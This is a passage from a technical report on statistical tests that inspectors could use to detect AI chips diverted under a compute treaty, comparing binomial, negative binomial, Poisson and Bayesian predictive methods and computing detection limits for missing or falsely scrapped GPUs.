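The table shows how the two sources of uncertainty grow with the fleet, with the same 4% rate and one-point uncertainty throughout.

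| Chips | Expected removals | Standard deviation from chance | Standard deviation from the uncertain rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 102 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 62 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 196 | 10,000 | 10,002 |

Chance and the uncertain failure rate matter equally at about 384 chips. Above that, the uncertain rate matters more, and for a large fleet chance hardly matters.

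### The parallel with a badly calibrated scale

If the assumed removal rate is wrong, the error in the expected number of removed chips grows in proportion to the fleet, like systematic error in nuclear accounting. The error from chance failures grows only with the square root of the fleet size, like random error. A test of claimed scrap that includes only the binomial variance therefore omits the systematic error, as a nuclear accounting test would if it assumed perfectly calibrated scales.

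The problem may be worse for chips. The standard deviation here is 1% of the whole fleet, while the imaginary uranium plant in the first section had a sigma-MUF of about 0.3% of its yearly receipts. Adding up several years does not help. If inspectors apply the same wrong rate for five years, the error in the total grows fivefold, while the chance variation grows only about 2.2 times.

Proof of destruction removes this uncertainty for the removals it covers, as it does with chance failure. If each removal in the example has a 90% chance of coming with proof, whatever its cause, the inspectors expect 400 unproven removals with a standard deviation of about 100. Unexplained missing chips are a separate count, and their rate is also uncertain. An estimate of that rate from a trial audit like the invented one in the section on records could be off by a factor of two or more.

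### Rates that differ between sites or batches: the negative binomial

The beta-binomial example gives the entire fleet one unknown rate. A fleet in several places may have a different rate in each, because one building is hotter or received a worse batch of boards. If the expected number of removals at a site varies according to a gamma distribution with mean $m$ and shape $r$, the actual number follows a negative binomial distribution:

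$$P(K=k) = \frac{\Gamma(k+r)}{k!\,\Gamma(r)}\left(\frac{r}{r+m}\right)^r\left(\frac{m}{r+m}\right)^k, \qquad \text{Var}(K) = m + \frac{m^2}{r}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. A small $r$ means that sites differ a lot, and as $r$ grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. The relative spread between sites is $1/\sqrt{r}$, so a spread of 25% gives $r = 16$.

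A rough estimate of $r$ for the variation between Titan's cabinets is 2, because the location effect that Min and colleagues found implies a relative spread of about 70% in the off-the-bus failure rate. An average cabinet had 5.6 such failures. The standard deviation would be 2.4 under a Poisson distribution, but it is 4.7 under the negative binomial. The spread between whole sites could well be smaller, because the hot and cool areas of a building average out.

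Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 20 sites of 5,000, with an average removal rate of 4% and a relative spread of 25% between sites. The expected number of removals is 200 per site. The variance at each site is 200 + 200²/16, or 2,700, so the standard deviation is 52, compared with 14 under the Poisson model. If the sites vary independently, their variances add up to 54,000, and the standard deviation for the whole fleet is 232.

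That is much less than 1,000, even though the rate at each site is as uncertain as before. Sites with low failure rates offset sites with high ones, but only if the causes of failure are local. The corrosion at Titan would not have averaged out, because the older GPUs all used the same kind of resistor. If an owner buys 100,000 boards with a shared defect and puts them in 20 buildings, the beta-binomial is more accurate.

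### Chips that leave in groups: the compound Poisson

Chips can also be linked because they leave together, for example when an operator scraps a baseboard of eight GPUs because one is faulty. If the number of removal events is Poisson with mean $\Lambda$, and each event removes a random number of chips $X$, the total has a compound Poisson distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \Lambda E[X], \qquad \text{variance} = \Lambda E[X^2]$$

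The variance divided by the mean is therefore $E[X^2]/E[X]$. With fixed groups of eight, this is 64/8, so the variance is eight times the mean. For 4,000 expected removals, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8 \times 4{,}000}$, or about 179.

When groups differ in size, the ratio of variance to mean is larger than the average group size. If half of the 4,000 chips leave singly and half leave in eights, there are 2,000 single removals and 250 boards, and the average event removes 1.8 chips. The variance is 2,000 + 250 × 64 = 18,000, which is 4.5 times the mean. A few large groups can account for most of the variance. If the operator scrapped all 4,000 chips in whole racks of 72 GPUs, the standard deviation would be 537.

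Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by counting scrapped boards instead of individual GPUs. If the register records which GPUs share a board, they can compare 500 scrapped boards, for example, with the number expected to fail, and the Poisson model applies again. They would still need to check how many GPUs on each board were dead, since an operator could scrap seven good GPUs with every bad one.

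The table compares the models for 100,000 chips with 4,000 expected removals.

| Assumption | Model | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips fail independently at exactly 4% | Binomial | 62 |
| Chips leave in eights, and the average rate is exact | Compound Poisson | 179 |
| 20 sites vary independently, with a 25% spread in rate | Negative binomial | 232 |
| Chips leave in racks of 72, and the average rate is exact | Compound Poisson | 537 |
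| One rate for all chips, uncertain by one percentage point | Beta-binomial | 1,002 |

These effects can occur together. If chips leave in groups of eight and their shared rate is uncertain by one percentage point, the standard deviation is about 1,016, barely more than for the uncertain rate alone. Inspectors should therefore improve their estimate of the rate first, since group sizes start to matter once that estimate is good.

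### Narrowing the rate by comparing similar fleets

Nuclear operators can recalibrate a scale against a known weight. The nearest equivalent for chips is to compare a fleet with similar fleets elsewhere. If ten other sites have the same type of GPU, bought at about the same time and cooled in the same way, their removals in the same year are a better guide to how many removals to expect than an industry-wide average.

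If all fleets had exactly the same failure rate, watching another 10,000 chips for a year would reduce the uncertainty from 1 percentage point to 0.19. But real sites differ, which limits how much data from peers can help. Suppose, for illustration, that most of the one-point uncertainty comes from causes that similar sites share, such as the model's design and age, and that the remaining differences between sites have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Data from ten peer sites with 10,000 chips each would then let inspectors predict the rate at the site they are testing to within about 0.27 points. For 100,000 chips, the standard deviation of the predicted number of failures would fall from 1,002 to about 280. More peers would help very little, because even a perfect average of the other sites would leave a standard deviation of about 260.

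The choice of peers matters. Min and colleagues did not pool Titan's older and newer GPUs, even though they were the same model in the same machine, because the two batches failed for different reasons. A register should therefore record when and where each board was made. Differences between Titan's cages suggest that temperature and workload also affect failure rates. But inspectors can't divide the fleet too finely. A peer group of 500 chips with a 4% rate would have about 20 removals, and chance alone would make the estimated rate uncertain by 0.9 percentage points, hardly less than the uncertainty the inspectors started with.

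The peers also have to count the same thing in the same way. On Titan, nvidia-smi listed fewer double-bit errors than the machine's central logs. Tiwari and colleagues explain that this was probably because a node sometimes shut down before the GPU had saved the error. Two sites with identical hardware could report different rates just because they used different tools. Using serial numbers to count the chips that leave for good would be safer than counting errors.

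A dishonest owner could also distort the comparison. If a company runs eight of the ten peer sites and overstates scrap at all of them, its false claims set the rate that inspectors treat as normal. Inspectors should at least leave out all of the tested owner's sites. That may be difficult when a few companies own most of the chips, and impossible if a government tells all the operators in its country to report the same false rate.

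The hardest case is an honest owner whose chips are the first to develop a new defect. The owner's reported failures would rise while its peers' stayed low, just as they would if it were reporting diverted chips as scrap. Physical evidence could distinguish the two cases. Titan's engineers traced its failures to a particular resistor, and an inspector with a sample of the failed boards could look for the same kind of fault. The location of the failures would also help, because a defect that worsens with heat should cause more failures in the hottest racks. Invented failures might lack that pattern, although an operator who had read the Titan papers would know to include it.

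## Building the significance test, and where the Gaussian version goes wrong

Once inspectors have agreed on error rates, they need a rule for how many missing chips are too many to blame on mistakes. Nuclear inspectors compare a balance with sigma-MUF, which deliberately leaves out clerical mistakes. The IAEA's statistical manual for inspectors (1982) defines an error as the gap between the measured value and the true one, and a mistake as any gap between the reported value and the measured one. Its tests assume that the data contain no mistakes. With chips, mistakes are almost the only innocent reason for a serial number to go missing, so the test has to begin with them.

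### The expected number of honest losses

The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the operator has diverted nothing and that every unexplained missing chip comes from an honest mistake at the agreed rates. Each kind of mistake has its own rate and its own exposure, meaning the number of chips to which it could happen. Multiplying the two gives an expected count, and the counts add up:

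$$\lambda = \sum_i E_i r_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the exposure and $r_i$ the rate for mistake $i$. The table does this for an invented site with 10,000 chips.

| Mistake | Chips exposed | Rate | Expected missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip scrapped, removal never recorded | 200 removals | 1 in 500 | 0.4 |
| Chip shipped, shipment never recorded | 500 shipments | 1 in 2,500 | 0.2 |
| Board lost among spares and repairs | 600 boards | 1 in 2,000 | 0.3 |
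| Chip present but still unread after rechecks | 10,000 chips | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

If the mistakes are rare and independent, each count is close to Poisson. A sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the inspectors need only the total expected count, $\lambda = 1$. Failed chips add to this total only when nobody records their removal. Twice as many failures in a year would raise the first row to 0.8 and leave the other rows unchanged.

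### Choosing the critical value

The critical value is the smallest number of missing chips that an honest operator would reach with a probability of at most 5%:

$$c = \min\{k : P(X \ge k \mid \lambda) \le 0.05\}$$

For an expected count of 1, the Poisson formula gives these probabilities:

| Missing chips | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 100% |
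| 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The critical value is 4 missing chips, which gives a false alarm probability of 1.9%. A threshold of 3 would be too low, because an honest operator would lose three or more chips 8.0% of the time.

Radiation laboratories use a similar test. A detector registers some counts even when a sample contains nothing radioactive, so the laboratory has to decide whether a sample has produced more than this background. MARLAP's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2004), a chapter in a manual by several US agencies, tabulates critical values for when the background is known well. At a 5% false alarm probability, the laboratory reports a detection above 1 count if it expects 0.1, above 3 if it expects 1, and above 9 if it expects 5. Applied to chips, these values mean raising an alarm at 2,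 4 and 10 missing.

If the expected number of innocent absences is below 0.051, a single absence is significant. This reproduces the IAEA's zero rule for areas that hold only countable items. At an illustrative rate of one innocent absence per 10,000 chips, a site with up to about 500 chips could follow the zero rule. A site with 100,000 chips would average 10 innocent absences and would have none in only about one year out of 22,000.

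An alarm alone does not establish how likely the operator is to be guilty, and Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker warn against assuming otherwise in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites divert chips and the test catches all of them. At a false alarm probability of 1.9%, about 19 of the 990 honest sites would also trigger an alarm, so roughly two thirds of the alarms would be false.

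The 1.9% also depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose one lost form covers a whole baseboard, so chips only go missing in groups of eight. An expected count of 1 missing chip would then mean an expected 0.125 lost forms. The chance of losing at least one form, which would push the count of missing chips above the critical value, is 12%. MARLAP advises laboratories to confirm that the Poisson model fits before they use its table. Chip inspectors could group missing serials by board and by paperwork and then count incidents.

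### The same test with a bell curve

A Gaussian test for an excess would raise an alarm when the count exceeds the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the threshold is

$$\lambda + 1.645\sqrt{\lambda}$$

The table compares the two rules. The site sizes assume one innocent absence per 10,000 chips.

| Expected missing | Site size | Gaussian threshold | Gaussian alarm at | False alarms | Exact alarm at | False alarms |
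|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.62 | 1 | 9.5% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.64 | 3 | 8.0% | 4 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 8.68 | 9 | 6.8% | 10 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 500,000 | 61.6 | 62 | 5.6% | 63 | 4.2% |

The two rules differ by one chip in every row. That difference hardly matters at a large site, but at a small one it can determine whether an honest operator is accused.

The Gaussian rule's false alarm probability can be higher than the table suggests, because it climbs with the expected count until the threshold passes the next whole number. With 2,200 chips at the same rate, the expected number missing is 0.22 and the threshold is 0.99, so one missing chip still raises an alarm. An honest operator loses at least one chip 20% of the time. Among 100 honest sites of this size, the Gaussian rule would falsely flag about 20 a year and the exact rule about 2.

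The Gaussian has the wrong shape for small counts. When the expected count is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.32, and a Gaussian with those values puts 38% of its probability below zero, which is impossible for a count. The real distribution is skewed upward, so large counts are more common than the Gaussian predicts.

MARLAP's simple repair for means above about 20 is to add half a count to the threshold, round down, and raise an alarm for any count above the result. At a mean of 50, this gives 62.1, which rounds down to 62, so the alarm comes at 63, as in the exact test. The repair also happens to give the right answer in the other three rows, but it doesn't at every small mean. At a mean of 0.4, it puts the alarm at 2, where the false alarm probability is 6.2%, while the exact critical value is 3.

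Nuclear inspectors often use a stricter threshold of three standard deviations, which would give a false alarm probability of 0.135% if the distribution were Gaussian. The next table compares the three-sigma rule with an exact test at the same probability.

| Expected missing | Three-sigma alarm at | False alarms | Exact alarm at | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.47% | 3 | 0.02% |
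| 1 | 5 | 0.37% | 6 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 12 | 0.55% | 14 | 0.07% |
| 50 | 72 | 0.20% | 73 | 0.13% |

The Gaussian test is still inaccurate with a stricter threshold. With 5 expected missing chips, the false alarm probability is four times the intended value, whereas under the 1.645 rule it was a third too high, because the skew of the Poisson distribution matters more far out in the tail. The false alarm probability in the row for a mean of 1 also depends on the treaty's wording, because the threshold is exactly 4. If the treaty put the alarm at the threshold instead of above it, 4 missing chips would trigger it, and the false alarm probability would be 1.9%.

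The skewness of a Poisson distribution is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the Gaussian approximation becomes more accurate as the expected count grows. At a mean of 1,000, the Gaussian and exact rules both raise the alarm at 1,053 missing chips, with a false alarm rate of 4.9%. ISO's *Capability of detection*, an international standard for laboratories, sets critical values for Poisson counts with the Gaussian approximation and discusses its accuracy in an annex.

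That reassurance holds only if inspectors know the rate. Suppose they expect 50 missing chips, but the true mean could easily be 25% higher or lower. The standard deviation of the count is then about 14 instead of 7, and an alarm threshold of 62 would cause a false alarm about 20% of the time. For a large fleet, the error from assuming a Gaussian shape is small compared with the error from underestimating the standard deviation.

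### Why no count gives exactly 5%

The exact test at a mean of 1 allows 5% false alarms but produces only 1.9%, because a count moves in whole steps. Lowering the alarm threshold from 4 missing chips to 3 raises the false alarm probability from 1.9% to 8.0%. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, illustrate the problem with a test whose outcome is like five coin tosses. A fair coin gives five heads 3.1% of the time and four or more heads 18.8% of the time, so no rule based on the number of heads has a false alarm probability of 10%.

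A randomized test can match the target false alarm probability exactly. In the coin example, it rejects the fair coin after five heads and, with probability 0.44, after four. For chips, inspectors would raise an alarm at 4 or more missing, and at 3 they would draw a random number and raise an alarm 51% of the time, which makes the average false alarm probability 5%. No government is likely to accept an accusation that depends on a random draw, and MARLAP leaves the randomized version aside for the similar reason that the outcome should depend only on the data.

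The mid-p adjustment, which Lancaster proposed in 1961, is a compromise. An ordinary p-value is the chance of a count at least as large as the one observed. The mid-p value counts only half of the probability of the observed count itself:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = P(X > x) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = x)$$

For 3 missing chips at a mean of 1, the mid-p value is the 1.9% probability of more than 3 plus half of the 6.1% probability of exactly 3, or 4.96%. That is just under 5%, so a mid-p test raises the alarm at 3, and its true false alarm probability is 8.0%. The mid-p test has the same critical values as the Gaussian rule in all four rows of the first comparison, but its critical value rises sooner as the mean grows. At a mean of 1.1, the mid-p test raises the alarm at 4, with a false alarm probability of 2.6%, while the Gaussian rule still raises it at 3, with a false alarm probability of 10%.

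The mid-p value is never less than half the ordinary p-value, so a mid-p test at 5% has a false alarm probability of at most 10%. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) gives the same bound. Agresti and Gottard, quoted in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011), defend the adjustment by arguing that an error rate close to the stated one is more sensible than one that is always too low. That is a good argument for a scientist who averages over many experiments, but it is weaker under a treaty. If the treaty guarantees a false alarm probability of at most 5%, an operator accused on the basis of a test whose actual probability is 8% has a legitimate complaint.

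A better way to use up the remaining 3.1% is to break ties with information that the count ignores. Habiger and Rudra do this in their coin example by rejecting some sequences with four heads and not others, depending on which toss came up tails. This choice is arbitrary for a coin but could be meaningful for chips, because installed boards should go missing less often than spares when the operator is honest. Suppose that 40% of honest absences are of chips that the records place in server racks. The parties could agree in advance that 3 missing chips raise an alarm only if at least two of them were in racks. An honest operator with 3 missing chips would meet that condition 35% of the time, so the total false alarm probability would be 4.1%.

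### When the rate comes from a trial audit

So far we have assumed that the inspectors know the expected count exactly. In practice they would estimate it, probably from a trial audit. Suppose a trial covers 20,000 chips for a year and finds 2 unexplained missing chips. For a new site with 10,000 chips, the best estimate of the expected count is 1, and the obvious step is to put 1 into the Poisson formula and raise the alarm at 4 missing chips.

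That step ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. If the true expected count at the site is 1, the trial will find 2 cases on average, but none 14% of the time. The estimated rate would then be zero, and a single missing chip would raise an alarm. Averaged over all possible trial results, this plug-in method gives false alarms 11% of the time, although each critical value is set for a 5% rate. In a more extreme example from MARLAP, a laboratory measures the background for only as long as the sample and expects 0.693 counts from each. There is then a 25% chance that the background measurement records no counts and the sample measurement records at least one.

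MARLAP therefore recommends its table of exact critical values only if the background measurement lasted at least ten times as long as the sample measurement. By that standard, a trial with 20,000 chip-years would be long enough for a site with 2,000 chips, but a site with 100,000 chips would need a trial with a million chip-years, which isn't feasible.

A predictive test accounts for uncertainty about the rate by giving the rate a probability distribution. This distribution starts from a prior, which describes what is known before the trial, and narrows as data arrive. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice when there is little earlier information. For a Poisson rate $r$ it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$, which in effect adds half a case to the number observed. After 2 cases in 20,000 chip-years, the rate has a gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and mean 2.5 per 20,000 chip-years.

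Averaging the Poisson formula over this distribution gives a negative binomial distribution for the number of missing chips among 10,000 new ones:

$$P(X=k) = \frac{\Gamma(k+2.5)}{\Gamma(2.5)\,k!}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{2.5}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^k$$

The fractions come from the sizes of the two groups. The trial supplied 20,000 of the 30,000 chip-years, and the new site supplies the other 10,000.

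| Missing chips | Honest chance if the mean is exactly 1 | Honest chance predicted from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 8.0% | 15.8% |
| At least 4 | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The critical value moves from 4 to 5. A Gaussian threshold fails here too, even if inspectors widen it for the uncertain rate. The usual formula gives $1 + 1.645\sqrt{1.5}$, or 3.01, so the alarm would go off at 4 instead of 5.

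The predictive test also works when the trial finds nothing, because the Jeffreys prior still allows for half a case. The alarm then comes at 2 missing chips instead of 1. If the true mean at the site is 1, the predictive rule produces false alarms 4.2% of the time on average, against 11% for the plug-in method. The predictive test is less sensitive, but a larger trial would reduce this loss, and inspectors could add each year's investigated cases to the trial data.

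A uniform prior adds a full case instead of half a case, which raises the chance of at least 5 missing chips from 3.0% to 4.5%. The critical value is still 5, but when the probability is close to the significance threshold, the choice of prior could decide whether there is an alarm, so a treaty would have to specify it.

### Net totals and the missing list

The inventory difference can be wrong in either direction, because a late receipt lowers it and a late removal raises it. If the two kinds of mistake follow independent Poisson distributions with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the difference has a Skellam distribution:

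$$P(D=k) = e^{-(\mu_+ + \mu_-)}\left(\frac{\mu_+}{\mu_-}\right)^{k/2} I_{|k|}\!\left(2\sqrt{\mu_+\mu_-}\right)$$

where $I$ is a modified Bessel function, which most statistical software can compute. The mean is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, but the variance is $\mu_+ + \mu_-$. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in the average and add up in the noise.

The Gaussian approximation works better here than it does for missing chips. The skews of the two Poisson distributions cancel when their means are equal, and the difference can be negative, as a Gaussian variable can. With an expected count of 1 in each direction, the Gaussian threshold is 2.33, so the test raises an alarm at a difference of 3 or more. The exact test also raises an alarm at 3, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%.

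The net total is the worse quantity to test. The imaginary data centre in the section on records had about 20 removals and 55 receipts not yet entered in the books on the day of the inventory. If it also had 1 expected unexplained missing chip, the net difference would average 21 − 55 = −34, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{76}$, or 8.7. A 5% test would raise the alarm at −19 or higher, which is 15 chips above the honest average. Inspectors could therefore accuse the operator of losing chips on a day when they had counted 19 more than the books listed.

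The missing list leaves out the 55 unrecorded receipts, and the paperwork explains the 20 late removals. With honest reporting, the expected number of remaining missing chips is 1, and the critical value is 4, only 3 chips higher.

The net total is also easier to manipulate, because an operator can delay receipts to hide a diversion. Surplus serials still need an explanation, but inspectors should test them separately and never subtract them from the missing ones.

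### Comparing one site with its peers

If inspectors have no trial audit, or doubt that it resembles ordinary operations, they can compare a site with other sites in the same year. Gamma-ray astronomers have the same problem, which they call the on/off problem. They count photons while the telescope points at a possible source, count again while it points at an empty patch of sky nearby, and test whether the source added any photons.

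If the tested site and its peers have the same rate, the total number of missing chips carries no information about which site is worse. Only the way the total divides matters. Given $n$ missing chips altogether, the number at the tested site has a binomial distribution, with a probability equal to the site's share of the exposure:

$$q = \frac{E_{\text{site}}}{E_{\text{site}} + E_{\text{peers}}}, \qquad p\text{-value} = \sum_{j=x}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}$$

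The formula no longer contains the unknown rate, so nobody has to estimate it or choose a prior for it. Cousins and colleagues trace the method to Przyborowski and Wilenski, who developed it to compare Poisson means.

Suppose a site with 10,000 chips is missing 4, and nine peer sites with 90,000 chips in total are missing 9. The tested site has 10% of the chips and 4 of the 13 missing ones. If every site loses chips at the same rate, the chance that the tested site would have at least 4 of the 13 is 3.4%, so the test raises an alarm. If the site were missing only 3, the corresponding chance would be 11%, and the test would not raise an alarm.

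The conditional test also works with a trial audit in place of the peers. With 2 cases in 20,000 trial chips, it sets the alarm threshold for a site of 10,000 chips at 5, with a p-value of 4.5%. The predictive test with a uniform prior gave the same result. Cousins and colleagues prove that the two calculations always agree, although one treats the rate as random and the other does not use the rate at all. According to *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026), astronomers also have an analytical formula for the Jeffreys version, and the Bayesian approach does not need a large number of events.

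Cousins and colleagues recommend wider use of the conditional test because, if its assumptions hold, its false alarm probability never exceeds the stated one. MARLAP accepts this guarantee but finds that the test has relatively little power, and it prefers approximations for routine laboratory work. A treaty inspector has more reason than a laboratory to value the guarantee, since the result could lead to an accusation against a state.

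For chips, the weak point is the assumption that honest sites share one rate. If an honest but careless operator has a true expected count of 2 instead of 1, the site will reach 4 missing chips 14% of the time. Some of this difference may come from how much hardware the site moves. Inspectors can allow for that by replacing the chip totals in $q$ with expected counts calculated from removals, shipments and spares, as in the first table of this section. The comparison could also mislead if peers belonging to the same owner are all misreporting.

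The same formula can test for too few missing chips. *Testing time variability of gamma-ray flux* (2013) gives the binomial test for both an excess and a deficit. If nine peers had 40 missing chips in total and the tenth site had none, the chance of that result would be 1.5%. The site may just keep careful records. But a site that fills empty slots with replicas would also report unusually few missing chips, so inspectors might want to switch on a few more of its boards.

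### Dividing the false alarms between two tests

Inspectors have two quantities to test, the unexplained missing chips and the claimed scrap. If each test has a false alarm probability of 5% and the two are independent, an honest operator faces at least one alarm 9.75% of the time. To hold the overall probability at $\alpha$, the separate probabilities must satisfy

$$1-\alpha = (1-\alpha_{\text{missing}})(1-\alpha_{\text{scrap}})$$

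If two tests share an overall significance level of 5% equally, each gets 2.53%. The IAEA manual uses this formula for two nuclear tests, one on MUF and one on the differences between the operator's measurements and the inspectors', and then criticises it. Both tests use the operator's data, so they are not independent, and there is no real basis for giving them equal shares.

The manual also gives an alternative from Avenhaus and Beedgen, which chooses the split that works best against a diverter who uses the most damaging strategy. In the manual's fuel plant example, the test of differences gets 3.5% and the test of MUF gets 2.1%. Among the strategies tried, this lowered the diverter's best chance of escaping all the tests only slightly, from 10.3% to 9.5%.

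The two chip tests are also slightly dependent. A clerk who forgets to record a scrapped board lowers claimed scrap by one and adds one missing chip, while a year with many failures tends to raise both. Inspectors don't need to model this dependence if they choose false-alarm probabilities for the two tests that add up to 5%, because the overall false-alarm probability is then at most 5%.

An equal split would waste part of the allowance, because the false-alarm rate of the test for missing chips can take only a few values. With an expected count of 1, that test uses 1.9% whether its share is 2.5% or 5%. It makes sense to set it first and give the remaining 3.1% to the scrap test, whose counts are large enough for its false-alarm rate to be set close to almost any percentage.

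The scrap test's threshold rises only modestly. For 10,000 chips with 400 expected removals and a removal rate uncertain by one percentage point, it goes from about 580 claimed chips at a 5% false-alarm rate to about 610 at 3.1%. An inspector who used a Gaussian with the binomial standard deviation of 20 would set the threshold at 433, and about a third of honest operators would exceed it. With the correct standard deviation of 102, the Gaussian threshold would be 568, and about 6% would exceed it. For scrap, using the wrong standard deviation therefore causes a much larger error than using a Gaussian.

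Testing many sites uses up the false-alarm allowance in the same way. If 20 honest sites each have an expected count of 1 and a critical value of 4, there is a 32% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Keeping the chance for the whole round at 5% would limit each site to a false-alarm chance of about 0.26%, which raises its critical value from 4 to 6. Inspectors could instead test the total for all 20 sites, where they would expect 20 missing chips and raise the alarm at 29. A result that Sandia National Laboratories reports for nuclear balance areas favours testing the total when a loss is spread over several sites, but the total doesn't show which site to visit.

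## How many diverted chips the test can detect

The detection limit is the smallest diversion that a test detects with 95% probability while wrongly flagging at most 5% of honest operators. For chips, it depends mostly on how the operator covers up the diversion. An operator who removes chips without changing the records adds to the number of unexplained missing chips, the equivalent of what the IAEA's 1982 manual calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). An operator who reports the same chips as burnt out adds to claimed scrap instead, and could divert tens of thousands of chips before the scrap total looked unusual.

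### The limit at one site

In the previous section's example, a site with 10,000 chips expects to lose one through honest mistakes, and inspectors raise an alarm at 4 missing chips. If the operator diverts $D$ chips, the alarm goes off whenever honest mistakes make up the rest:

$$\text{detection probability} = P(X \ge c - D)$$

Here $c$ is the number of missing chips that triggers the alarm, and $X$ is the number lost through honest mistakes, which follows a Poisson distribution.

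| Diverted chips | Honest losses needed for an alarm | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or more | 8% |
| 2 | 2 or more | 26% |
| 3 | 1 or more | 63% |
| 4 | None | 100% |

The detection limit is therefore 4 chips. A radiation laboratory with the same background and threshold would need a sample that averages about 6.8 counts, because radioactive decay is random and the sample might produce fewer counts than its average. A diversion is a fixed number of chips, so it adds no such randomness.

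For larger sites, the limit is the alarm level minus the number of honest losses that the site reaches at least 95% of the time. As an illustration, the next table assumes that one chip in 10,000 goes missing through honest mistakes each year.

| Chips | Expected honest losses | Alarm at | Detection limit | 3.29 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 |
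| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 500,000 | 50 | 63 | 24 | 23.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 118 | 34 | 32.9 |

The last column uses the Gaussian approximation from nuclear accounting, which allows 1.645 standard deviations to limit false alarms and another 1.645 to limit missed diversions. It is never off by much more than one chip, so it is accurate enough for the larger numbers below.

### A country with a million chips

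In this illustrative example, a country has 1,000,000 chips, and 4% of them permanently leave service each year, the top of the range supported by evidence on failures. That makes 40,000 legitimate removals a year. The government wants to divert some chips and report them as scrap, and inspectors try to detect this by checking whether total reported removals are too high.

If the inspectors know the removal rate only to within one percentage point, the number of removals has a standard deviation of 10,002, nearly all of it from the uncertain rate. They would raise the alarm at about 56,450 claimed removals, and the detection limit would be $3.29 \times 10{,}002$, or about 33,000 chips.

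| What inspectors know | Standard deviation | Alarm above | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate to within 1 percentage point | 10,002 | 56,450 claimed | 33,000 |
| Removal rate to within 0.27 points, from similar fleets | 2,707 | 44,450 claimed | 8,900 |
| Removal rate exactly | 196 | 40,320 claimed | 650 |
| Every removal proved, record errors 1 in 10,000, uncertain by 30% | 32 | 152 missing | 100 |
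| Every removal proved, record errors exactly 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 116 missing | 33 |

No inspector could achieve the binomial test's detection limit of 650 chips, because nobody knows the removal rate exactly. An inspector who relied on that limit would set the alarm at 40,320 and accuse nearly half of all honest countries.

In the last two rows, the inspectors have proof that every scrapped chip was destroyed, so they only need to test the unexplained missing chips, of which they expect 100. If they know the error rate exactly, the standard deviation is 10 and the limit is 33 (34 with the exact Poisson calculation). If the error rate is uncertain by 30%, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100 + 30^2}$, or about 32, and the limit is about 100.

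The gap between 33,000 and 100 closes only when nearly every removal has proof. If 90% of removals have it, inspectors expect 4,000 removals without proof, and the detection limit for diverted chips hidden among them is about 3,300. The limit falls to about 340 at 99% and about 39 at 99.9%. An operator would divert chips by the route least likely to be detected, so a very sensitive test for missing chips achieves little if inspectors don't check scrap.

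These limits rest on several assumptions:

- Inspectors read the serial number of every chip in the country that is supposed to be there, and no replica fools them.
- The book list is complete. This would need something like the regime in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agreements, in which authorities track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility.
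- Record errors happen one at a time. If each lost form covered a board with eight chips, the variance would be eight times as large, and the limit of 33 would become 93.
- Each test has the whole 5% false alarm allowance to itself. With the 3.1% that the previous section left for scrap, the limit of 33,000 would rise to about 35,000.
- The Gaussian approximation is good enough. With a beta distribution for the uncertain removal rate, the alarm level moves from 56,450 to about 57,700, but the limit is still about 33,000.

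The second assumption is far from true today. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the US export authority's records of licences and export filings show the total a customer has received over time, not what is on site now. The general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, and only one class of approved data centres has to keep them and report twice a year.

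### Inspecting scrapped chips

Inspectors who examine the chips in the scrap store only have to check that each one is real, dead and correctly numbered. They do not have to predict how many chips should have failed.

Nobody has to examine all 40,000 boards. Suppose there are $N$ scrap claims, $M$ of them false, and inspectors pick $n$ at random. The number of false claims in the sample has a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and the chance that the sample contains none is

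$$P(0) = \frac{\binom{N-M}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^M$$

Setting this chance to $\beta$ and solving for $n$ gives the IAEA manual's formula for the sample size:

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/M}\right)$$

For 95% detection, $\beta$ is 0.05. If 1,000 of 40,000 claims are false, inspectors need $40{,}000 \times (1 - 0.05^{1/1000})$, or about 120 checks.

| False claims among 40,000 | Random checks for 95% detection |
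|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 |
| 100 | 1,180 |
| 34 | 3,370 |
| 10 | 10,350 |
| 1 | 38,000 |

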